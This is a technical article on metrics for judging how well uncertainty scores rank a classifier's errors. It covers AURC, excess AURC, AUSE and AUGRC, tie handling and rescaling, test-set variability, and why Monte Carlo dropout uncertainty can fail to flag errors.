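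$$\mathrm{AURC}^* \approx \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For small error rates, this is close to $r^2/2$. It is about 0.001 at an error rate of 5%, 0.02 at 20% and 0.15 at 50%.

The integral approximates the exact sum well for test sets of the usual size. For their CIFAR-100 network, Geifman and colleagues calculated 0.04802 from the exact sum over 10,000 images and 0.04800 from the integral. The exact value is larger by roughly $r/(2N)$. This difference matters for ten predictions, where the integral gives 0.021 and the exact sum gives 0.031.

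### Excess AURC

Geifman and colleagues subtract the oracle's value from AURC and call the result excess AURC, or E-AURC:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*$$

Excess AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking. It is 0.088 for ranking A and 0.081 for ranking D. For a single set of predictions, $\mathrm{AURC}^*$ is constant, so AURC and excess AURC put competing scores in the same order. The two measures can disagree when the predictions differ, as the predictions may with Monte Carlo dropout.

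Geifman and colleagues introduced the subtraction to allow comparisons between problems, but excess AURC still tends to be larger on harder problems. Using maximum softmax probability, they measured 0.0048 on CIFAR-10, 0.051 on CIFAR-100 and 0.100 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They took this increase as evidence that excess AURC captures the difficulty of a problem. Their tables list the values multiplied by 1,000, so CIFAR-10 appears as 4.78.

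For comparison, a random order has an excess AURC of about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.062 for the CIFAR-10 network, 0.24 for the CIFAR-100 network and 0.25 for the ImageNet network. The softmax ranking's excess is about 8%, 21% and 40% of these values. Relative to a random order, the ImageNet ranking is still clearly worse than the CIFAR-100 ranking, although the two networks have similar error rates.

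Zhou and colleagues mention a version by Cattelan and Silva that rescales excess AURC between a minimum and a maximum. If the oracle scores 0 and a random order scores 1, ranking A scores 0.52 and ranking D scores 0.48, so both remove only about half of the avoidable area.

### Ties

The formulas above assume that every prediction has a different score. Geifman and colleagues state this assumption and promise a rule for duplicate scores, but their paper never provides one.

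Ties occur in practice. The share of 20 dropout passes that vote for the predicted class can take at most 20 values. Maximum softmax probability can also produce ties at the top of the ranking, because software using single precision rounds it to exactly 1 once the other classes together have a probability below a few in a hundred million. Errors near the top raise AURC the most, so the order within such a group can noticeably change the score.

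Suppose that in ranking A the predictions at positions 4, 5 and 6 have the same score and one of them is wrong. AURC is 0.120, 0.095 or 0.075, depending on whether the software places the error at position 4, 5 or 6. If the software keeps tied cases in their original order, rearranging the test file can change the result.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) avoids this by using the expected selective risk under a random order within each tied group. In the example, this gives 0.096, the average of the three values. Zhou and colleagues' general formula for AURC instead accepts all tied predictions together, as a real threshold would, so all three contribute the risk at $k = 6$ and AURC is 0.108.

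Neither rule depends on the order of the test file. Under both, a constant score gets an AURC equal to the error rate, as it should. Without a tie rule, a constant score could match the oracle if the file listed all the errors last.

### Sparsification curves and AUSE

In optical flow, a program estimates how far each pixel has moved between two frames of a video. The endpoint error for a pixel is the distance between its estimated and true displacements. Some pixels are much harder to estimate than others, such as those that another object hides in the second frame, so researchers wanted an uncertainty score for each pixel.

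They tested such scores with sparsification plots. They sorted the pixels by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and plotted the mean error of the remaining pixels. If the score is good, the curve falls as more pixels are removed. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, cite examples of these plots going back to 2006. On frames from an animated film, removing the most uncertain 20% of pixels halved the mean error of one of their own networks.

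Each plot also has an oracle curve, made by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. Ilg and colleagues noticed that the oracle curve differs between flow methods because each method makes different errors. A sparsification curve can be low just because the method's errors are small, so they subtracted the oracle curve from the sparsification curve and called the difference the sparsification error. AUSE is the area under the sparsification error curve.

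Because of the subtraction, a method can make more accurate predictions than another and still have a worse AUSE. On the film frames, an older method called ProbFlow estimated motion more accurately than one of Ilg and colleagues' networks, with a mean endpoint error of 1.87 pixels compared with 2.58. But ProbFlow's AUSE was higher (0.162 compared with 0.117), meaning it was worse at indicating where its own estimates were wrong.

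As an example, the ten predictions start with a mean 0/1 error of 0.2. Removing the least trusted prediction in ranking A removes an error, and the mean falls to 0.111, the same as for the oracle. With the next removal, the oracle's mean falls to zero, but ranking A loses a correct prediction and its mean rises to 0.125. It keeps rising until it reaches 0.25, with four predictions left. The next removal removes the second error, and the mean falls to zero. The gaps between the two curves add up to 0.88 over the ten steps, so their mean is 0.088.

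Gaps in different parts of the curve can produce the same area. *U²Flow* (2026), an optical flow method, achieved a lower AUSE than the earlier PDC-Net+ on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. But PDC-Net+ was slightly better at the start of the curve, where only the most uncertain pixels have been removed, so a user who wants to discard just a few pixels might reasonably choose it.

### From motion to classification

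Because AUSE needs only a score and an error for each prediction, it soon spread to other tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) gives a formula based on the mean absolute error for any task in which a network predicts a number. Other papers use the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors. *ImmuVis* (2026), on a model for microscope images of tissue, includes both versions for this reason.

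The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* pairs AUSE with the area under the random gain curve, or AURG. AURG is the area between the flat line for a random order and the sparsification curve, so higher is better. Ranking A has an AURG of 0.080 and ranking D has 0.088. AUSE and AURG always add up to the area between the random line and the oracle, which is 0.169 in the example.

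*PDC-Net+* (2021), a paper on motion estimation, includes sparsification plots for both the endpoint error and PCK-5, the share of points whose estimated position is within five pixels of the true one. Under PCK-5, each pixel counts as either correct or incorrect, like a classifier's prediction.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, applied AUSE to regression and classification. In the regression task, a network estimated the distance to every point in a street scene, and they measured its error with the root mean squared error. In the classification task, another network assigned every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. They ranked the pixels by predictive entropy and measured the error with the Brier score.

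The Brier score of a prediction is the squared distance between its probabilities and the true answer:

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - y_k\right)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A confident correct prediction has a Brier score near 0 and a confident error has one near 2. A two-class prediction with equal probabilities gets 0.5 whichever class is true.

The Brier version of AUSE measures something different from the version that counts errors. Suppose the ten predictions are for a two-class problem and have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. With the Brier score as the error, ranking A has an AUSE of 0.156 and ranking D has 0.089. When each error counts as 1, the values are much closer, at 0.088 and 0.081. The gap is wider with the Brier score mainly because A's error at position 4 has a confidence of 0.93 and therefore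 a Brier score of 1.73, much larger than the score of a low-confidence error.

The Brier version of AUSE also depends on calibration. Moving all ten confidences halfway towards 0.5 doesn't change the predicted classes or the order of the predictions, so AURC for ranking A stays at 0.120, but the Brier version of AUSE falls from 0.156 to 0.073. A method can therefore reduce this AUSE by making its probabilities less extreme, without ranking any error lower.

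A third version combines the two kinds of error. In *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024), the oracle removes the misclassified cases first, and the curve shows the Brier score of the remaining predictions. This order doesn't always minimize the Brier score. For example, a correct prediction that gives its class a probability of 0.2 and each of eight other classes 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.72. A wrong prediction that gives the predicted class 0.51 and the true class 0.49 has a Brier score of only 0.52, but the oracle removes it first. The curve for a real score can therefore fall below the oracle's curve, and AUSE can even be negative.

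### When AUSE equals excess AURC

With 0/1 error, the two measures are the same apart from scaling. Removing the $N-k$ most uncertain predictions leaves the $k$ most trusted ones, whose mean error is the selective risk $R_k$. A sparsification curve is therefore the risk-coverage curve drawn from right to left.

The oracles are also the same. Removing the largest errors first means removing the wrong predictions before the correct ones, which is how the hindsight oracle ranks them. Writing $R_k^*$ for its selective risk, and averaging the gap over all steps, gives

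$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(R_k - R_k^*\right) = \mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^* = \text{E-AURC}$$

This is why ranking A scores 0.088 on both and ranking D scores 0.081. Ilg et al. and Geifman et al. introduced the same subtraction in the same year for different tasks, and neither paper cites the other.

*Structured SIR* (2026), a paper on aligning medical images, also gives the averaged form, but with the cases in the wrong order. It numbers them from most to least uncertain and then averages the first $i$, which are the cases that should be removed. Numbering them from least to most uncertain gives the measure described in the paper's text.

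The identity requires the same predictions, the same 0/1 error and no rescaling. Under these conditions, reporting both AUSE and excess AURC adds no information. AUSE also cannot exceed AURC, because the oracle's own AURC is never negative:

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^* \leq \mathrm{AURC}$$

This gives a quick check on published results. If a table lists an AUSE above the AURC for the same method, at least one of the conditions failed or the table contains a mistake. The check is useful for the published values of TRUST, a method discussed in a later section.

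### Dividing by the initial error

The most common reason for a large AUSE is rescaling. Ilg and colleagues divided each curve by the mean error measured before any removal, so every curve started at 1. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the same division in its formula, while *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on river flow forecasts, does not rescale AUSE.

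In the example, dividing by the initial error of 0.2 turns ranking A's 0.088 into 0.44 and ranking D's 0.081 into 0.41. Both results are well above the AURC values of 0.120 and 0.112, although the rankings have not changed.

The argument for rescaling is that unscaled AUSE depends on the size of the errors as well as their order. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), on reconstructing three-dimensional fields from images, uses a normalised AUSE to compare conditions for this reason and reports the raw values only for reference. The argument is strong in regression, where measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the unscaled AUSE by a hundred. Rescaling removes this effect.

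Rescaling helps less with 0/1 error, which has no units to remove. It doesn't change how competing scores rank for one classifier, because it divides all their AUSE values by that classifier's error rate. But it can reverse the order of two classifiers. For example, an unscaled AUSE of 0.02 becomes 0.1 for a classifier with a 20% error rate, while 0.01 becomes 0.2 for one with a 5% error rate.

Even after rescaling, the AUSE of a random ranking depends on the error rate. In a large test set, it is about 0.97 at an error rate of 5%, 0.89 at 20% and 0.69 at 50%. Rankings worse than random can score above 1. In the example, the rescaled AUSE would be 2.27 if both errors were at the top.

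### What makes AUSE values comparable

Papers also differ in whether they rank pixels within each image or across the whole dataset. Ilg and colleagues calculated a rescaled curve for each image and averaged the curves. They warned that this gives easy and hard images the same weight, and that a pixel with a tiny error in one image can count as much as a pixel with a huge error in another. Gustafsson and colleagues instead ranked all pixels in the dataset together. *SLURP* (2021) uses per-image curves because sorting every pixel in the dataset would take too much memory.

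Suppose the ten predictions in ranking A are pixels from two images, with positions 1 to 5 in the first and 6 to 10 in the second. In the first image, the error ranks fourth of five, which gives an unscaled AUSE of 0.05. In the second, the error ranks last, which gives an AUSE of 0. The average is 0.025, compared with 0.088 when all ten pixels are ranked together. The per-image average doesn't penalise ranking the first image's error above the second image's correct pixels.

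Papers also calculate the final score differently. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022), on estimating a camera's motion, sums the gaps instead of averaging them, so its values grow with the number of points on the curve. *ImmuVis* uses 100 evenly spaced removal fractions, which is usually enough for a smooth curve. A coarse grid can miss part of the gap or exaggerate it.

The table shows how much these choices matter for ranking A. Each row changes one choice from the version that gives 0.088.

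| A paper must state | Choice in the basic version | Changed to | AUSE of ranking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| the error measure | 0/1 error | Brier score, with the confidences above | 0.156 |
| any rescaling | none | division by the initial error | 0.44 |
| how it groups predictions | all together | average over two images | 0.025 |
| the removal steps | one prediction at a time | two at a time | 0.108 |
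| how it summarises the gaps | mean | sum | 0.88 |

A paper also needs to state which uncertainty score it uses, how its oracle orders predictions and how it handles ties. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether an AUSE of 0.1 in one paper is better than 0.4 in another.

Comparisons within a paper are safer when all the uncertainty scores rank the same predictions. In *PDC-Net+*, several scores ranked the motion estimates of one network, so they shared an oracle curve and any difference in AUSE came from the ranking. Monte Carlo dropout often changes some of the predictions, in which case a fair report includes each method's error rate alongside its AUSE.

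## What can distort a comparison by AURC or AUSE

If adding Monte Carlo dropout to a classifier lowers its AURC, dropout may have improved the order of the predictions, or the classifier may make fewer errors. A few errors may also have moved away from the top of the ranking, where each error raises AURC the most. AURC alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The same problems affect AUSE, which equals excess AURC when every error counts as 1.

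### Fewer errors or a better order

Averaging the dropout passes can change the predicted class. Training with dropout also produces different weights, so a comparison between "dropout" and "softmax" may involve two different networks. For each single-pass score, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, considered networks trained with and without dropout and kept whichever did better on validation data. For maximum softmax probability, they kept the dropout-trained network on three datasets and the other network on the remaining three.

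A more accurate classifier can have a better AURC and excess AURC even if it ranks its predictions no better. If a network has a 10% error rate, its dropout version has an 8% error rate, and both rank their predictions at random, then on a large test set AURC falls from 0.100 to 0.080 and excess AURC falls from 0.095 to 0.077. Both measures improve by about a fifth. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, but a bad ranking still adds less to AURC when the classifier makes fewer errors. Traub and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found excess AURC still sensitive to accuracy.

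Cattelan and Silva's rescaled version, normalised AURC, divides excess AURC by the gap between a random order and the oracle:

$$\text{N-AURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{r - \mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

where $r$ is the error rate. Both random rankings now score 1, whatever the accuracy. For a single set of predictions, however, normalised AURC orders competing scores exactly as AURC does, so it keeps the heavy weight on errors near the top.

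Removing the effect of accuracy can also make a better classifier look worse. Ranking A from the previous section has ten predictions, with errors at positions 4 and 10. Suppose dropout corrects the error at position 10 and changes nothing else. Any user would prefer the corrected classifier, and AURC falls from 0.120 to 0.110. But excess AURC rises from 0.088 to 0.100, and normalised AURC rises from 0.52 to 1.11, which is worse than a random ranking. Both rise because the corrected error was already ranked last, where it should be, while the remaining error is ranked ahead of six correct predictions.

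The failure AUROC also falls, from 0.69 to 0.33. The failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction ranks above a random error, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured it for maximum softmax probability. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so the accuracy should be reported with it.

A rough calculation can show whether higher accuracy alone could explain a lower AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. The average had an AURC of 0.0022 and an error rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.0045 and 3.4% for the better single network. If AURC fell in proportion to the error rate, as it does for random rankings, it would have dropped only to about 0.0036. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better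 ranking.

Even so, the averaged network may not be the safer one. It made fewer errors than the single network (25 versus 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 versus 10), and AURC does not reflect this difference.

Zhou and colleagues left Monte Carlo dropout and other ensemble methods out of their AURC experiments because these methods can change accuracy. They cite work suggesting that such methods mainly improve the predictions and may do little for the uncertainty estimates. The published TRUST results, discussed in a later section, compare methods with different accuracies.

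Scores from the same averaged passes, such as maximum mean probability and mutual information, avoid this problem because they share every prediction.

### Five requirements for a measure

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC has a deeper flaw, which would remain even if every classifier had the same accuracy. They set out five requirements for a measure that summarises a ranking over all thresholds:

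1. It responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the best one.
4. It works with any confidence score, including scores that don't come from the classifier's own output.
5. It works with any measure of error, such as one that corrects for unequal class sizes.

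They judge that AURC fails the second and third requirements, and that excess and normalised AURC inherit both failures. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy and can't handle errors of different sizes. The average Brier score measures ranking and calibration together and works only for scores that are probabilities.

They trace AURC's failures to the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of accepted predictions. Selective risk is useful to a patient whose scan the system has already accepted at a fixed threshold, because it gives the chance that this accepted prediction is wrong. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, Traub and colleagues argue, what matters is the chance that a new case will be both wrong and accepted. They call this a silent failure. Their generalized risk therefore divides by all $N$ cases:

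$$G_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j = \frac{k}{N}\,R_k$$

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the mean of $G_k$ over all $k$. Lower is better. An error at position $j$ adds $(N-j+1)/N^2$, so moving an error one position down the ranking always lowers AUGRC by $1/N^2$, whereas the reduction in AURC depends on the error's position.

With ten predictions, the errors at positions 4 and 10 in ranking A contribute 0.07 and 0.01. Those at positions 6 and 7 in ranking D contribute 0.05 and 0.04. The table also includes ranking A after the correction described above.

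| | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A (errors at 4 and 10) | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Ranking D (errors at 6 and 7) | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Ranking A with position 10 corrected | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

D has a better AURC than A, but A has a better AUGRC and failure AUROC. Every measure penalises A's error at position 4, but AURC penalises it so heavily that the well-placed error at position 10 can't make up for it. In a large test set, an error at the edge of the top 1% gets 4.6 times the average weight in AURC and about twice the average weight in AUGRC.

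For large test sets, AUGRC depends only on failure AUROC and the error rate:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,r(1-r) + \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The second term is the oracle's score, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds to it. A random order scores $r/2$. The formula gives 0.07 for ranking A and 0.08 for ranking D. These values differ from the exact scores because the formula leaves out a term of $r/(2N)$, which matters only in small samples.

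AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are either both wrong, or one wrong and ranked above a correct one. Traub and colleagues describe it as the whole probability, but when every prediction is wrong, that probability is 1 and AUGRC is 0.5, the upper limit they give.

### AUGRC also needs the accuracy beside it

AUGRC depends on accuracy by design, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses it as the main measure for image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered inputs. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images with basic data augmentation, the paper's new method has an AUGRC of 0.022, compared with 0.028 for standard adversarial training. The new method also has a lower error rate, 11.8% compared with 14.9%.

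Solving the formula for failure AUROC gives about 0.86 for the new method and 0.87 for the standard one. The new method's lower AUGRC on these images therefore comes from fewer errors, since its ranking is no better. The same check works for any paper that lists both AUGRC and accuracy. It doesn't work for AURC, because two rankings with the same accuracy and failure AUROC can have different AURC values.

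### What changes in practice

Traub and colleagues tested how often AURC and AUGRC rank confidence scores differently. They compared 13 scores, including three from Monte Carlo dropout, on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and everyday objects in broad categories. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, each the same size as the original and drawn with repeats allowed. On five of the six datasets, the three best scores under AUGRC differed from the three best under AURC.

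Statistical tests on the bootstrap samples indicated that the rankings under each measure were stable, so chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the changes between measures. Some of those changes still involve tiny differences. On the everyday objects, AURC puts the maximum mean probability from dropout in fourth place and ordinary maximum softmax probability in seventh, while AUGRC reverses these places. But the two AUGRC values are 0.00689 and 0.00686, averaged over only two training runs, and the softmax score came from a network trained without dropout. If a paper reported only the places, this dataset could support an argument for or against dropout, depending on the measure.

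Their most detailed case compares predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with DeepGamblers on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers trains a network with an extra output for abstaining and uses that output as its uncertainty score. It had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but dropout entropy had the better AURC.

A few confident errors caused the reversal. DeepGamblers made 446 errors, of which only four fell in the most trusted 27% of the ranking, but errors near the top raise AURC sharply. In a test set of 10,000 images, one error at position 100 adds about 0.00046 to AURC. That is nearly half the oracle's AURC of about 0.0010, which comes from ranking all 446 errors last. Under AUGRC, the same error adds only about a tenth of the oracle's value.

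Traub and colleagues found highly ambiguous and mislabeled images among the most confident errors of both methods. If a clear photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a good classifier will answer "cat" with high confidence, and the test will count this as a confident error. A better confidence score would rank that image higher and be penalized more. They suggest that AURC may therefore amplify label noise, though this evidence comes from a small number of images in one dataset. Checking the labels of the most confident errors takes little time and could show whether this is a problem in a particular test set.

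### The case for AURC

Moving an error down the ranking always lowers AURC, and so does correcting one. AURC violates the second requirement only if we measure the quality of a ranking by failure AUROC, which gives equal value to every swap of an error with a correct prediction. Someone who considers one very confident error worse than two moderately confident ones has no reason to measure it that way.

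At any single coverage, selective and generalized risk also rank competing scores in the same order, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by the coverage. AURC weights all coverages equally, whereas AUGRC weights the selective risk at each coverage by that coverage, so the risk at 10% counts a tenth as much as the risk at 100%. The choice between them therefore depends on how much low coverages should matter.

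AURC's emphasis on confident errors is appropriate when a laboratory lets a classifier decide only the clearest tenth of its cases and has people review the rest, because nobody would catch an error in that tenth. Luo and colleagues defend the same emphasis for language models. For a hospital that plans to automate 60 to 90% of its cases, the selective risk at 5% coverage matters little, and AUGRC suits it better. In both situations, an area restricted to the plausible range of coverages would be more informative than either full area. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this purpose.

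Later papers differ in which measure they put first. Zhou and colleagues mention the criticism without arguing against it, and still treat AURC as the leading measure. Albzour and Lam use AURC as their primary endpoint. Sournac and colleagues put AUGRC first and also report AURC and failure AUROC.

Sadib and colleagues report both AURC and AUGRC for their thyroid classifier, and the three uncertainty scores come in the same order under each. The average AUGRC is 0.023 for maximum probability, 0.026 for variance and 0.030 for mutual information. Such agreement makes a conclusion more credible, because the conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight confident errors should get.

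### How much the test set matters

A published AURC is calculated from a limited number of test images, so another sample would give a different value. Zhou and colleagues define the population AURC as the value over the whole distribution the images come from. They show that the usual formula is biased in finite samples but consistent, meaning it approaches the population value as the test set grows.

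The trouble is again greatest at the top of the ranking. To weight an error correctly, the formula needs to know what share of the whole population ranks below it, and it has to estimate this share from the sample. If the true share is $\beta$ and the sample has $n$ images, the mean squared error of the estimated weight is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{n(1-\beta)+1}$$

With 1,000 images, the typical error in a weight is about 0.03 for a prediction in the middle of the ranking, 0.3 at the edge of the top 1% and 0.7 at the edge of the top 0.1%, where the true weight is 6.9. The weights are therefore least certain for the misclassifications that affect AURC most.

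Zhou and colleagues prove that the overall estimation error shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, although their abstract gives a faster rate that the proof doesn't support. At the proven rate, ten times as many images reduce the error by a factor of about 2.7. They also split the test sets of several image and text datasets into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples, and the estimates came steadily closer to the value for the full set as the batches grew. SELE, an alternative formula that other researchers had proposed as an approximation that is easier to train on, stayed too low even for large batches.

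Medical test sets are often small enough for this to matter. Albzour and Lam used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the images into five parts and testing each part with a network trained on the other four. Each part has about 183 images, and the single network made about six errors in each. One error at position 10 would add 0.016 to a part's AURC, more than three times the average AURC of 0.0045.

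Albzour and Lam's most striking figures each depend on where a single image falls in the ranking. The averaged networks made no errors until coverage reached 72.8%, against 18.3% for the single network, but one wrong label could greatly change either percentage. They note that the averaged networks' lower AURC in all five parts is better evidence. They also advise caution about their significance test (p = 0.028), because the five training sets overlap.

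### Comparing scores on the same images

The thyroid study shows why separate confidence intervals can mislead. Sadib and colleagues calculated AURC on five parts of 1,000 images each, with 95% intervals from bootstrap samples. In the first part, mutual information had an AURC of 0.045 (0.035 to 0.056) and maximum probability had an AURC of 0.036 (0.028 to 0.045). The intervals overlap in all five parts, so a reader might conclude that the two scores are about equally good.

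But maximum probability did better than mutual information in all five parts. Both scores rank the same predictions, so a sample that happens to include many errors raises both AURC values. A paired bootstrap calculates the difference between the two values within each sample, which removes most of this shared variation. In that comparison, mutual information was clearly worse.

Pooling the parts into one ranking causes a different problem, because each part has its own trained network and a confidence of 0.9 from one network may be less reliable than 0.9 from another. For Albzour and Lam's single network, the average AURC over the five parts is 0.0045, but the pooled value is 0.0072. For the averaged networks, the corresponding values are 0.0022 and 0.0020. The improvement is therefore 52% when AURC is averaged over the parts and 72% when they are pooled. Albzour and Lam base their statistical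 claims on the separate parts.

Sadib and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing each score with its percentile within its own part before pooling. For mutual information, the pooled AURC was then 0.0450, the same as the average over the parts.

None of these intervals measures how much the result would change if someone retrained the network. Zhou and colleagues' theory covers a fixed model, and a bootstrap over test images reuses the same trained networks. Sournac and colleagues trained every model with three random seeds, and the results sometimes varied widely between seeds. For one established method, the standard deviation of AUGRC on attacked images was 0.002 with basic data augmentation but 0.036 with a different kind, so a single run in the second setting would be weak evidence about the method.

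### What to report

A reader can judge a claim that dropout improves the ranking if the paper includes:

- **the accuracy of every method**, and in medical uses the number of errors of each type
- **the risk-coverage curve**, with the range of coverages that users would plausibly choose
- **AURC and AUGRC**, with the formula, the rule for ties and paired intervals for the differences between scores
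- **maximum softmax probability from the same weights**, with dropout turned off, so that a change in training can't pass for a better score
- **results from several training seeds**, calculated separately for each trained network before averaging

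## Why dropout uncertainty can miss a classifier's errors

Dropout can move an error down the ranking only if the masks disturb the network's output more on that error than on correct predictions. The training objective doesn't require this, and it may not happen for several reasons. Some follow from the mathematics of dropout, some are supported by experiments, and some are conjectures. A later section covers another proposed cause, noise in the trained weights, which is the basis of TRUST.

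### Errors that every mask shares

A network with some of its units masked out is called a thinned network. Thinned networks all take their weights from the same trained network, so they can all make the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose a skin classifier has learned to associate a ruler in the photograph with malignancy, because doctors tended to measure the moles that worried them. Suppose 100 units respond to the ruler, and each adds 0.1 to the margin, the logit for "malignant" minus the logit for "benign". For a harmless mole next to a ruler, the margin is 10. With a dropout rate of 0.5, each mask removes about half of these units and the software doubles the rest, so the margin stays near 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Even when the margin falls to 8, the network gives "malignant" a probability above 0.999. The passes therefore agree, and every dropout score ranks this error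 among the most trusted predictions.

If a single unit carried the whole signal, the margin would be 20 on half of the passes and 0 on the other half, so the passes would clearly disagree. But training with dropout discourages the network from relying on single units. The resulting redundancy protects the network against missing units, and it probably also makes the passes agree on the same errors.

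By definition, an error on which all the passes agree gets a low disagreement score. The best evidence on how often real errors are like this is indirect. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, applied dropout to a trained network at many randomly chosen rates and calculated the share of images on which the predicted class changed. They compared this with the share on which networks trained from different random starting weights disagreed. They divided each share by the error rate of the sampled network, because inaccurate networks disagree more with any other network.

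In tests on CIFAR-10 with three networks, whose accuracies were 64%, 71% and 90%, independently trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than dropout samples did each time. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap widened on harder problems and with more powerful networks. A map of the predictions showed the dropout samples clustered around the network they came from. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) also reports that averaging over dropout masks was less accurate than averaging over independently trained networks, as one would expect if the masks differ too little.

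These results show that thinned networks are similar, but Fort and colleagues counted changes of class over all images and did not examine errors separately. Dropout scores also use changes in probability too small to change the predicted class. A more direct test would count the errors on which every pass gives the same wrong class a high probability. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attribute dropout's failure in a cough detector to such errors. The next section covers that detector's ranking.

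Separately trained networks don't fully solve the problem either. If rulers appear next to most malignant moles in the training photographs, five networks trained on those photographs may all learn to rely on rulers.

### Spread that doesn't follow the data

Many users expect dropout uncertainty to rise where training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on regression problems with a deliberate gap in the data. In the one-dimensional version, the true function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, none of them between −0.5 and 0.5.

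Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a slow but more faithful method than dropout.

Both Bayesian methods gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals became wider but still no wider in the gap than elsewhere. Retraining the network from other random starting weights changed the fitted curve but not this pattern.

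In the two-dimensional version, the training points surrounded a circular hole, and the function had ripples inside the hole that the training data didn't cover. The Gaussian process had 500 training points, while the dropout network needed 10,000 to fit the training data about as well. The dropout network's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance there was the same as outside. The Gaussian process's variance was higher in the hole.

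Combining dropout networks trained from different starting weights improved the result. These networks differed most where data were scarce, so their combined uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the data, much as in the Bayesian methods. Combining networks trained without dropout resembled those methods even more closely. The improvement therefore came from the separate training runs, so this approach requires training several networks.

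According to *Deep Insights*, choosing the kind of Gaussian process that Djupskås and colleagues used as a standard builds in the assumption that uncertainty increases far from the data. The large errors in the two-dimensional hole are stronger evidence, because a warning would have been useful there regardless of that assumption. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and a single dropout rate, and they call for further experiments before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout entirely.

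They also studied only regression and did not test whether the variance ranked the errors. Their maps suggest a poor ranking, because a flat variance can't separate the bad predictions in the hole from the good ones outside it. A classifier could behave differently, because the softmax changes how variation in the logits appears in the probabilities.

### A proof for shallow networks

For the simplest networks, dropout variance cannot rise in a gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, the variance of the output is

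$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its randomly masked output weight and $b$ is a constant term. Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so its squared positive part is convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex.

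The variance anywhere between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those inputs. If it is 0.01 at $x=-1$ and 0.008 at $x=1$, it can't exceed 0.01 at $x=0$, even if the nearest training example is far away. This limit holds for any optimiser, penalty or dropout rate.

Foong and colleagues also compared dropout with a much more accurate sampling method in a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of training points. The sampling method gave clearly higher variance between the clusters, while dropout was as confident there as at the data. Dropout's overconfidence therefore came from the approximation, not from the network or its prior.

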